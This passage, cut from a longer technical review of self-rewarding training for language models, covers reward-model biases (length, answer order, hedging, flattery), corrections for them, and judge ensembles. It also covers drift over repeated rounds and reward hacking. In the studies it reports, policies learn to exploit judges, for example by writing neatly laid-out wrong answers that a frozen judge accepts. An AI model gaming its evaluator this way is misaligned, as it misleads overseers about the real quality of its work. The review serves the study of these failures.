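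The usual remedy is a length penalty, without which DICE barely improved on its starting model. A penalty can easily overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer and an incorrect one, both averaging under 200 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, even though their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. These models penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a longer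 correct one.

A fixed penalty per character also applies equally to every prompt, even though "Why are there leap years?" may need three sentences and a request for a complete history of the calendar may need several pages. Tuning the penalty so that winning and losing answers have the same average length doesn't guarantee the right length for either prompt.

### Answer order

Order bias, also called position bias, is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Swapping the answers reveals it without human labels. In the experiments of Mikhailov and colleagues, judges chose the first-listed answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second-listed answer in both orders in 4.2%. On average, 64.8% of verdicts, including ties, stayed the same after a swap. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts and Qwen2.5-7B kept 31.1%.

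Developers can have the model judge each pair in both orders and discard the pairs with conflicting verdicts. This doubles the compute needed for judging, and verdicts that agree can still be wrong. With a small judge like Qwen2.5-7B, it would also discard most of the labels.

Order bias is probably the easiest of these biases to make harmless. If a developer shuffles the answers independently of their content, a judge that always picks the first one is right about half the time and favours no particular kind of answer, so its mistakes behave like random flips. If position alone decides 19% of verdicts, about 9.5% of the labels are wrong as a result, which would leave 81% of the correct update. A fixed order is much more dangerous. If the pipeline always listed the newest model's answer first, order bias would favour whatever distinguished that model's answers.

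Scoring answers one at a time avoids this form of the bias, but order within a prompt can still matter. When Fein and colleagues listed multiple-choice options in the prompt, reward models' accuracy varied by 2 to 28% depending on the position of the correct option.

### Style, overconfidence and flattery

Style bias rewards a recognisable way of writing regardless of its quality. To measure it, Fein and colleagues calculated the probability each of ten language models assigned to an answer, relative to the other models. An answer to which Llama assigns an unusually high probability, for instance, is written in a Llama-like style. They then correlated these relative probabilities with the scores from each reward model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some styles. This test didn't compare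 the scores with human preferences, so part of the correlation could come from real differences in quality between models.

To test for overconfidence, the researchers used known correct answers as the standard instead of human preferences. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer with this hedge. Moonshot reported a similar weakness in Kimi K2's critic.

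Flattery, or sycophancy, includes praising users and agreeing with their mistakes. Fein and colleagues tested for agreement with mistakes by adding a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model could answer correctly without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. For example, a reward model might correctly answer that 1900 wasn't a leap year, but reward the policy for agreeing with a user who thinks it was.

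These biases are harder to correct with a simple rule. A developer can forbid the model from praising the question, as Moonshot did, but a rule against agreeing with users would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from the reward model's internal representation of an answer, the long list of numbers, or vector, that its final layer converts into a score. To find the direction that represents hedging, the team ran the same answers with and without a hedge and subtracted the average vector of one group from that of the other. After rescaling this difference to length 1 to get a direction $p$, they replaced each vector $h$ with

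$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The product $p^\top h$ measures how strongly hedging appears in the vector, so the formula subtracts exactly that part. For example, suppose hedging has a strength of 3 and counts for −0.5 per unit in the final score, while the rest of the vector adds 2 points. The hedged answer scores 0.5 and the same answer without the hedge scores 2. After the correction, both score 2.

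The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining. It reduced bias against hedging in all five models. In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, the length correction reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. Each correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, by less than a point.

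Some biases have no such direction of their own. The correction for flattery couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A simple correction didn't work for style bias either. Even a workable correction can remove useful information. Nulling directions for stated confidence strengthened the link between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but at full strength weakened it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

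The correction is also harder to apply to self-rewarding methods, because it works on a vector that feeds directly into a score. A judge writes its grade as text, and an implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of many tokens. The correction might be adapted to either, but these experiments tested it only on separate reward models.

### Adding more judges

Several judges can outvote one judge's peculiar mistake, but they offer less protection when they make the same mistakes. A common estimate of how many independent judges a panel is worth is

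$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges count as nine. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and independent judges would almost never have produced such an item.

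*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence on preference data as 3.5 independent judges would. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt gave about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a new family adds more independent information than a new prompt.

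The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, so even a few effective votes can help. In PRIMEAPE, however, a vote among the five best judges did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Those five agreed with one another more than with people, and on 8.9% of comparisons they unanimously gave a verdict that the annotators had rejected. Asking the same policy to grade an answer several times should help even less, because it mainly averages out random variation between grades. Using outside judges also gives up part of the saving and independence that self-rewarding was meant to provide.

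### Why self-rewarding is especially exposed

A small bias causes only a few wrong rankings on a fixed set of answers, but training can shift a policy toward the answers the bias favours. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about human raters, gives the example of a bias that moves the preference between two answers from an even split to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that shift equals a reward difference of 0.12. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. If the two answers started out equally likely and were the only options, the policy would give the favoured one 77% of the time.

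Building preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a batch increases exposure to the judge's biases. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus 0.3 times its length, with quality and length unrelated and both measured in standard deviations. The best-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.69 standard deviations above the mean in quality, nearly as good as the 1.77 a perfect judge would achieve. But it is also about half a standard deviation longer than average, and the worst-scoring answer is about half a standard deviation shorter. Training on these pairs consistently pushes the policy toward longer answers. Random noise of the same size as the length term would reduce the quality of the chosen answer just as much but create no gap in length.

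Any fixed reward model has this problem to some degree. The risk is greater when the same model generates and judges the answers, because it is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles, as in the Caesar anecdote.

Freezing the judge prevents training from changing its standards but doesn't remove its existing biases. Stale labels also make training less effective. Wilson and colleagues labelled a trained model's responses with majority answers from the original model. These answers were correct on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for the current model's majority answers, but they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes.

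Reading the judge's reasons doesn't reliably expose a bias either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the reasons judges had given for their verdicts, but not the answers being judged. When a verdict disagreed with the human label, readers could infer the judge's choice from 87% of the explanations and the human choice from only 2%. A test of whether a judge's reasoning matches its conclusion would therefore miss most of these mistakes.

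## Drift and reward hacking over repeated rounds

A bias that does little harm in one round can grow over several, because each round's labels come from a model that earlier labels helped to train. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt and ranked them by implicit reward, and the researchers trained it with DPO to prefer the top-ranked answer to the bottom-ranked one. The implicit reward always compared the current model with the original one, whereas DICE changes its reference model every round.

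Most of the prompts came from the training sets of five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. The team withheld the correct answers from the model, so they could use the tests to measure how self-labelling affected accuracy. Llama-2's average accuracy fell from 49.35% after fine-tuning to 48.00% after one round and 40.08% after two. Llama-3's changed little, from 80.24% to 80.99% and then 80.71%. But starting with the better model only delayed the decline, as Llama-3's accuracy fell to 79.32%, 75.55% and 68.59% over the next three rounds.

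### Softening labels when successive models disagree

Wang and colleagues blame overconfident labels. Suppose a model writes two good explanations of leap years, and people would be evenly split on which is better. The implicit reward still scores one slightly higher, DPO treats that one as definitely better, and training widens the gap between their scores. The next round's responses are then ranked using a reward shaped by that arbitrary choice.

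CREAM estimates how far to trust the labels by ranking the same answers twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the round before. It measures their agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which also served as a reward in *URPO*. It then trains on each preference pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+), \qquad C = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

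Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers the current model ranks highest and lowest, and each $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss with the winner written first.

Suppose the current model ranks five answers in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the previous model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The models agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two (A against B, and D against E), so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$ and $C = 0.8$. The loss gives a weight of 0.8 to A beating E and 0.2 to E beating A. Training then stops widening A's lead over E once the policy gives A an 80% chance of winning.

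In practice CREAM averages $C$ over all the prompts in a round, so 0.8 is only this prompt's contribution. The average determines how much CREAM softens the labels in that round. Every pair gets the same softening, even if both models rank it the same way, so the method doesn't single out the doubtful labels.

The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, in percent. In the last row, a separate reward model produced the labels with help from the tests' correct answers.

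| Method | Llama-2, round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| With an extra penalty on the DPO loss | 48.40 | 48.08 | 81.03 | 81.81 |
| CREAM with a hand-picked $C$ | 48.22 | 49.95 | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| CREAM | 48.83 | 50.51 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| External labels | 58.86 | 59.35 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

CREAM prevented the collapse. In the longer Llama-3 run, it peaked at 83.65% in round three and was still at 82.73% after round five, when plain self-rewarding had dropped to 68.59%. It was much less successful at improving the weaker model, Llama-2, which gained little more than one point over its fine-tuned score, compared with 10 points from external labels.

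Agreement between successive models does not show that either is correct. The two models share most of their knowledge, and the later one was trained on the earlier one's labels, so both could easily rank the answer with the invented Caesar anecdote first. A model that stopped changing would agree perfectly with its predecessor even if both were wrong. With CREAM, average agreement in the second round was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for plain self-rewarding, yet the models' rankings were still correct on at most 70% of test pairs. When Wang and colleagues compared rankings with those of the external reward model instead of the previous model, Llama-2's first-round average rose from 48.8% to 50.2%, while Llama-3's hardly changed.

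In the first round, CREAM has no earlier implicit reward to compare with the current one, so it ranks the answers by their raw probability under the original model. The current implicit reward subtracts the logarithm of that probability, which tends to make the two rankings disagree. Average agreement in this round is 0.39 in an appendix but 0.73 in the main text, for what appears to be the same pair of models. If training used 0.39, the loss gave more weight to the reversed labels than to the model's own.

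### The self-confirming loop

Majority-vote training can also collapse, as the mathematics experiments showed. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper at the ICML conference, tried to find out which property of the wrong rewards does the damage. They defined three measures, two of which are simple averages over the $G$ responses to a question:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \rho_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

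The reward used in training is $r_i$, the reward from the answer key is $r_i^*$, and the reward the policy would have assigned by itself is $\tilde r_i$. Reward noise, $\rho_{\text{noise}}$, is the average error of $r_i$ relative to $r_i^*$. Policy-reward coupling, $\rho_{\text{self}}$, is how closely $r_i$ follows $\tilde r_i$.

The eight earlier responses to the question about leap years from 1896 to 1904 ended in 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the correct answer is 2. A majority vote wrongly rewards the four 3s and not the three 2s, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.875. The coupling is 1, because the policy's own vote is the reward. If a second model's votes had changed the majority answer to 2, the noise would have been zero and the coupling 0.125.

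The remaining measure, $\rho_{\text{sym}}$, is the balance between over-reward (rewarding wrong responses) and under-reward (failing to reward correct ones):

$$\rho_{\text{sym}} = \frac{\text{under-reward}}{\text{over-reward}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are correct. Errors that ignore correctness would make the two terms equal, so a negative value means too much over-reward. Suppose the model also answers a second question correctly all eight times. Over both questions together, 11 of 16 responses are correct, so random errors would produce 2.2 under-rewards for every over-reward. The actual ratio is 3 to 4, or 0.75, and the measure is −1.45.

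Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. They added errors to correct rewards and separately controlled the errors' amount, direction and dependence on the policy. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, over-rewarding did more harm than under-rewarding, and errors that depended on the policy's own answers did more harm than independent ones. This fits earlier evidence that coherent errors are worse than random ones.

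They then took ordinary majority voting and used the answer key to correct some of its mistakes during training:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6 |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4 |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1 |
| All over-rewards | 96.0 |
| All under-rewards | 74.8 |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped about as much as correcting every under-reward. The comparison is a little unfair. A wrong majority answer always has at least as many votes as the correct one, so majority voting never produces fewer over-rewards than under-rewards, and 30% of the over-rewards could be a large number of corrections. The experiment with equal noise doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that over-rewards do more harm.

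### An ensemble to weaken the loop

Their remedy, RLER, trains several copies of the policy together. The copies start out identical but train on different questions, so their answers gradually diverge. In the main experiment, two copies each write eight responses to a question, and all 16 responses vote on the answer. A response's reward is then

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{hard}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{soft}}$$

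where $r_{\text{hard}}$ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, $r_{\text{soft}}$ is the answer's share of the votes, and $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in the majority answer. If 3 has half the votes, 2 has three-eighths and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a response ending in 3 earns 0.75 and one ending in 2 earns about 0.19. With a plain vote they would earn 1 and 0. When confidence is low, the method also leaves some of the majority's responses out of the update. After training, it merges the copies into one model, so running the model costs no more than before.

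| Test and model | Before | Own majority vote | Ensemble | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.5 | 57.4 | 71.5 | 93.2 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.7 | 48.4 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.7 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

The headline result, that the ensemble came within 3.6% of training on correct answers, is a relative figure for the first row, where the absolute gap is 1.4 percentage points. On arithmetic, the best version, with four copies, still trailed training on correct answers by 21.7 points for the Qwen model. Most of the improvement there came from pooling the votes, which raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6% before the other refinements.

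Self-labelling reduced the share of problems that the arithmetic model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The share was 89.2% before training. It fell to 60.2% with majority-vote training and 75.8% with the ensemble, whereas training on correct answers raised it to 95.5%. The self-trained models became more reliable on problems they usually got right, but no longer found many of the correct answers they used to find occasionally.

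Training on written self-judgements worked much worse than training on votes in competition mathematics, lowering accuracy from 25.7% to 13.4%. An ensemble of judges might help, but RLER relies on votes, which are hard to count when answers are open-ended. The judges are also copies of the same model, so they begin with the same knowledge. If the original model consistently answers that 1900 was a leap year, its copies may all repeat the error even after training on different questions.

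### Consistent moral verdicts that are no more valid

Moral dilemmas have no answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue well about such dilemmas also learns to judge well. They had a large Gemma-4 model extract dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*, then used a logic solver to check that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They paired each of the 156 remaining dilemmas with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 prompts.

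The policy was a Gemma-4 model with about 4 billion effective parameters. For each prompt, it wrote eight arguments and then judged all 28 pairs in both orders, for a total of 56 judgements. If the verdict changed when the arguments swapped places, the pair counted as a tie. The policy and the judge were the same network, so every update changed both.

Before training, the team compared the judge with human ratings on 15,000 pairs of arguments. Where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it picked the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time, nearly as often as a model several times larger. That's a better check than most self-rewarding studies make, and the judge seemed good enough to learn from. These were the results after two passes through the prompts:

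| Measure | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |
| As judge, leaves a pair of arguments undecided | 33.5 | 47.3 |
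| As judge, agrees with people on pairs decided both before and after | 82.4 | 82.2 |

The policy became much more decisive and more consistent. It didn't get better at resisting one-sided stories, a weakness the researchers call moral sycophancy, and its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). A developer who measured only consistency would have concluded that the policy's moral judgement had improved.

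The model seems to have learned a way of speaking from the training reward. Words such as "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with reward and became far more common. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, the one the user supplied. Prompting had a similar effect. When the researchers showed the untrained model four suitable examples, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

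The answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite a length penalty. The penalty compared each answer with the other seven in its group, so it had no effect when all eight got longer together. Rules that rank answers within a group can miss drift shared by the whole group.

After training, the judge left many more pairs of arguments undecided, mostly because its verdict depended on which argument came first. On pairs that it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people as often as before. At least on arguments written by people, then, the judge could no longer tell some arguments apart, but it hadn't started to prefer worse ones. The same weights gave steadier verdicts on moral questions, but this consistency didn't carry over to judging arguments, where their verdicts became less steady.

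Two further runs reproduced the gain in consistency and produced more sycophantic models than the main run. One used synthetic dilemmas, and in the other the reward also shaped the model's private reasoning. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each configuration once. They also included no run with a fixed judge, so the results could come from rewarding argument quality in general rather than from self-judging.

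### Wrong answers that a frozen judge accepts

A fixed judge would have prevented one of those changes, but a policy can learn to exploit a judge that never changes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows this most directly. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. It judged its own answers without an answer key and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

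In that run the judge changed along with the policy, so the higher acceptance rate could have meant the judge had become more lenient. Zhou therefore froze the original judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average, no more elaborate, and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

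The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

If a judge accepts every correct answer and 90% of wrong ones, the gap between its acceptance rate and the model's accuracy is 72 points when accuracy is 20%, but only about 14 points when accuracy is 84%. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was 8.6 points. Self-rewarding is therefore most vulnerable to this error on tasks the model can barely do, where improvement would be most useful.

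Other judges also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. A panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers the policy gave after training. When Zhou instead rewarded the policy for matching the answer key exactly, the judge's acceptance rate stayed level, so the self-judged reward caused the inflation. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

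The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. In another run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy barely changed. The method requires that the judge can solve the problem and that the problem has one recognisable answer. A question like "Why are there leap years?" has many good answers, so the judge could reject a good explanation because it differs from its own.

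### Whether fresh labels cure reward hacking

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses "overoptimization" to mean that a reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Online RLHF should help, because it retrains the reward model on answers that the model currently scores too highly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, and its score counted as the true quality. In each round it labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used it to train a policy with 410 million parameters.

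Fresh labels greatly reduced overoptimization. In the first round, strong optimization drove the policy's true score below zero. In the fourth, the score stayed positive even when the policy had moved equally far from its starting point, provided each round restarted from the original fine-tuned policy. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version tested.

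How each round built on earlier ones mattered as much as the labels. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds despite fresh, correct labels.

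This is a problem for self-rewarding methods, which usually continue from the latest policy. Restarting is also harder for them because the same model is both policy and judge, so resetting one resets the other. A developer could save the labels from every round and retrain on all of them, but those labels would include the judge's mistakes. The models in this experiment were very small and the labeller was simulated, so the number of useful rounds may not carry over to large models and human labels.

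In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so the policy influences its own future reward. Standard training ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. They call the resulting cycle alignment collapse. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors.

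They calculate what standard training omits. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns numerical scores, the corrected reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score and $U(y)$ is the answer's true value. The last factor measures how far the score would move if the reward model trained on this answer, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\gamma\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$ is 0.5, the correction lowers a score of 3 to 2 for an answer whose true value is 1, and raises a score of 2 to 2.5 for an answer whose true value is 3. The policy is then trained to favor the better answer, even though the reward model still scores it lower.

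No one knows $U(y)$ in practice, but the change in an answer's score between two successive versions of the reward model can estimate it, because training on an answer moves its score towards the true value. An answer whose score has just fallen was probably overrated.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both forms with a Llama policy of 1 billion parameters, using a frozen copy of the same size in place of the human labeller. Another model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that used the labeller's preferences to correct the reward beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons. The version that used only changes in score won 54.6%, with ties in 374 of its 817 comparisons. The first version needed extra labels when choosing answers, which may explain part of its advantage, so the second is closer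 to what a developer could do.

In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. A larger reward model substantially improved ordinary retraining. Fresh labels therefore can't correct errors caused by the reward model's limited capacity. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a new form of hacking.

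In both studies, the labels came from an oracle outside the training loop. A self-rewarding model produces its own labels, so new ones are fresh only in that they cover its latest answers.

### Telling noise, drift and exploitation apart

A falling score after several rounds can mean that the labels were noisy from the start, the judge changed, or the policy learned to exploit a flaw that was always there. These problems often occur together, but each needs a different experiment to detect it.

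| Problem | What to compare | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | One judge's labels with trusted labels, on answers from before training | The judge already makes errors |
| A changing judge | Judges from successive rounds, on one fixed set of answers | Verdicts change although the answers are the same |
| A policy exploiting a fixed flaw | Answers from successive policies, with one frozen judge | The judge accepts more wrong answers, or its scores rise without a rise in quality |

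Let $A(j,p)$ be the accuracy of the judge from round $j$ on answers from the policy of round $p$. The total change by round $t$ splits into two parts:

$$A(t,t) - A(0,0) = \big[A(0,t) - A(0,0)\big] + \big[A(t,t) - A(0,t)\big]$$

Suppose the original judge labels 80% of the original policy's pairs correctly, and the round-three judge labels 60% of the round-three policy's pairs correctly. The 20% of labels that were wrong at the start are noise. If the original judge labels 65% of the new pairs correctly, then 15 points of the fall in accuracy come from the new answers and 5 from the change in the judge.

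The part due to new answers isn't necessarily exploitation. Even a real improvement in the policy can lower a judge's accuracy, because good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones. Zhou's evidence of exploitation is stronger because the judge accepted more answers that were definitely wrong, while the number of wrong answers hardly changed. Repeating a judgement or reversing the order of the answers can expose random noise, but only a comparison with trusted labels exposes coherent noise, a bias that the judge applies every time.

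A judge that trains alongside the policy can improve. In *J-Zero*, such a judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gain on chat. A policy does not always learn to exploit a fixed judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the reward stayed fairly accurate as the policy trained, and longer responses did not earn higher rewards. Both methods had firmer evidence than the model's opinion of its current answers, since *J-Zero* used answers known to be better and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used questions with definite answers.

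The remedies for drift and reward hacking conflict. Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting but makes it easier for the policy to exploit. Updating the judge on the policy's latest answers can prevent that exploitation, but only if the labels for those answers are better than the judge's own.

Wang and colleagues didn't test a frozen judge on successive policies, so the cause of Llama-2's fall to 40.08% remains uncertain. The low agreement between successive models shows that rankings changed a lot between rounds, and an accuracy of at most 70% means that many labels were wrong. Measuring how much each problem contributed would require trusted labels on answers from several rounds, and for open-ended prompts those labels have to come from people.

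## Combining self-generated labels with a few human ones

A self-rewarding run may not need many human labels. A developer can collect a small set of labels before training and have the model generate more, as in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (SER) and *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The developer can also keep collecting a few labels during training, as in *AERO*, *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). All five studies aim to reduce the need for human labels, but people supplied the outside labels in only one of them.

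| Study | When outside labels enter | Who or what supplied them | Number per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* | Before self-labelling | People for three datasets, GPT-4 for the fourth | 15% of the reward model's training pairs |
| Kim and colleagues | Before self-labelling | GPT-4 | 2,000 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Before and during | A program, GPT-4 or a reward model | 1,600 before, 500 to 4,000 during |
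| *AERO* | During | A reward model | 18,300 to 31,500 |
| Ye and Benton | During | Claude Opus | From about 3,000 for the story task |

Like the DICE team, Kim and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels as human.

### Extending a small seed

SER trains a reward model that later scores answers for a separate policy. After training on the human-labelled seed data, the reward model estimates the probability that each of two answers to an unlabelled question is good. If one estimate is above 0.55 and the other is below 0.45, SER adds the pair to the training data with the higher-scoring answer as the winner. When few such pairs remain, it switches to pairs whose estimates differ by at least 0.3, such as two good explanations of leap years at 0.9 and 0.58. It stops when neither rule yields enough pairs.

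The table shows how often reward models built on Llama-3-8B predicted held-out preferences correctly, in percent.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Seed only | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness dialogues | People | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Summaries | People | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| Stack Overflow | Users' votes | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

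The 15% figure understates how much human labelling went into these results. Before using the seed labels, the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred answers from a separate 30% of each dataset. The seed was 15% of the 65% they had set aside for reward modelling. So people's choices on about 40% of a human-labelled dataset shaped the final reward model, compared with 95% for the version trained on the full 65%.

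The seed models were also surprisingly weak. On the Anthropic data, the reward model trained on roughly 11,500 seed pairs scored only seven points above chance, so some of the later gain may simply come from more training. On Stack Overflow, the seed alone did as well as the full dataset, so there was no gap to close.

The SER paper offers a proof that accuracy never falls between passes if the confident labels are right more than half the time. That condition is too weak, because a reward model that is right 70% of the time could easily get worse by training on labels that are right 60% of the time. In the paper's own experiments, a 13-billion-parameter Llama lost accuracy on UltraFeedback in its second pass.

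Having people label all the Anthropic reward-model data cost 67 cents per example and gave 70.5% accuracy. When people labelled 60% and SER labelled the rest, the average cost fell to 40 cents and accuracy was 71.8%. With a human-labelled seed of only 15%, the cost was 10 cents and accuracy was 68.6%. When GPT-4o labelled that seed instead, the cost was 0.2 cents and accuracy was 67.6%. Human seed labels therefore added about one point of accuracy on this test, which measures agreement with people's choices.

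Kim and colleagues skip the reward model. They train a policy with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, then run three rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. The policy writes two answers to each prompt and labels them by implicit reward, much as in DICE, but the reward always compares the current policy with the model from before any preference training. In a one-round test, this gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 15.1%, compared with 13.7% when the previous round's model was the reference, as in DICE, and 12.8% with no reference model.

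Their method also softens doubtful labels. Unlike CREAM, it softens only the 10% of pairs on which the policy is least confident, with a weight of 0.9 for the original label and 0.1 for the reverse. The policy in training is a poor check on labels that its own recent version made, so an exaggerated version of it measures the confidence:

$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

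Here $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the scores that the current policy and the reference model give each possible next token, before conversion to probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token whose score has risen from 2.0 in the reference model to 2.4 in the current policy gets 2.6. This takes no extra computation, because DPO already needs both sets of scores. Softening raised the final win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%, so most of the improvement over the seed model's 9.0% came from the self-labelled pairs.

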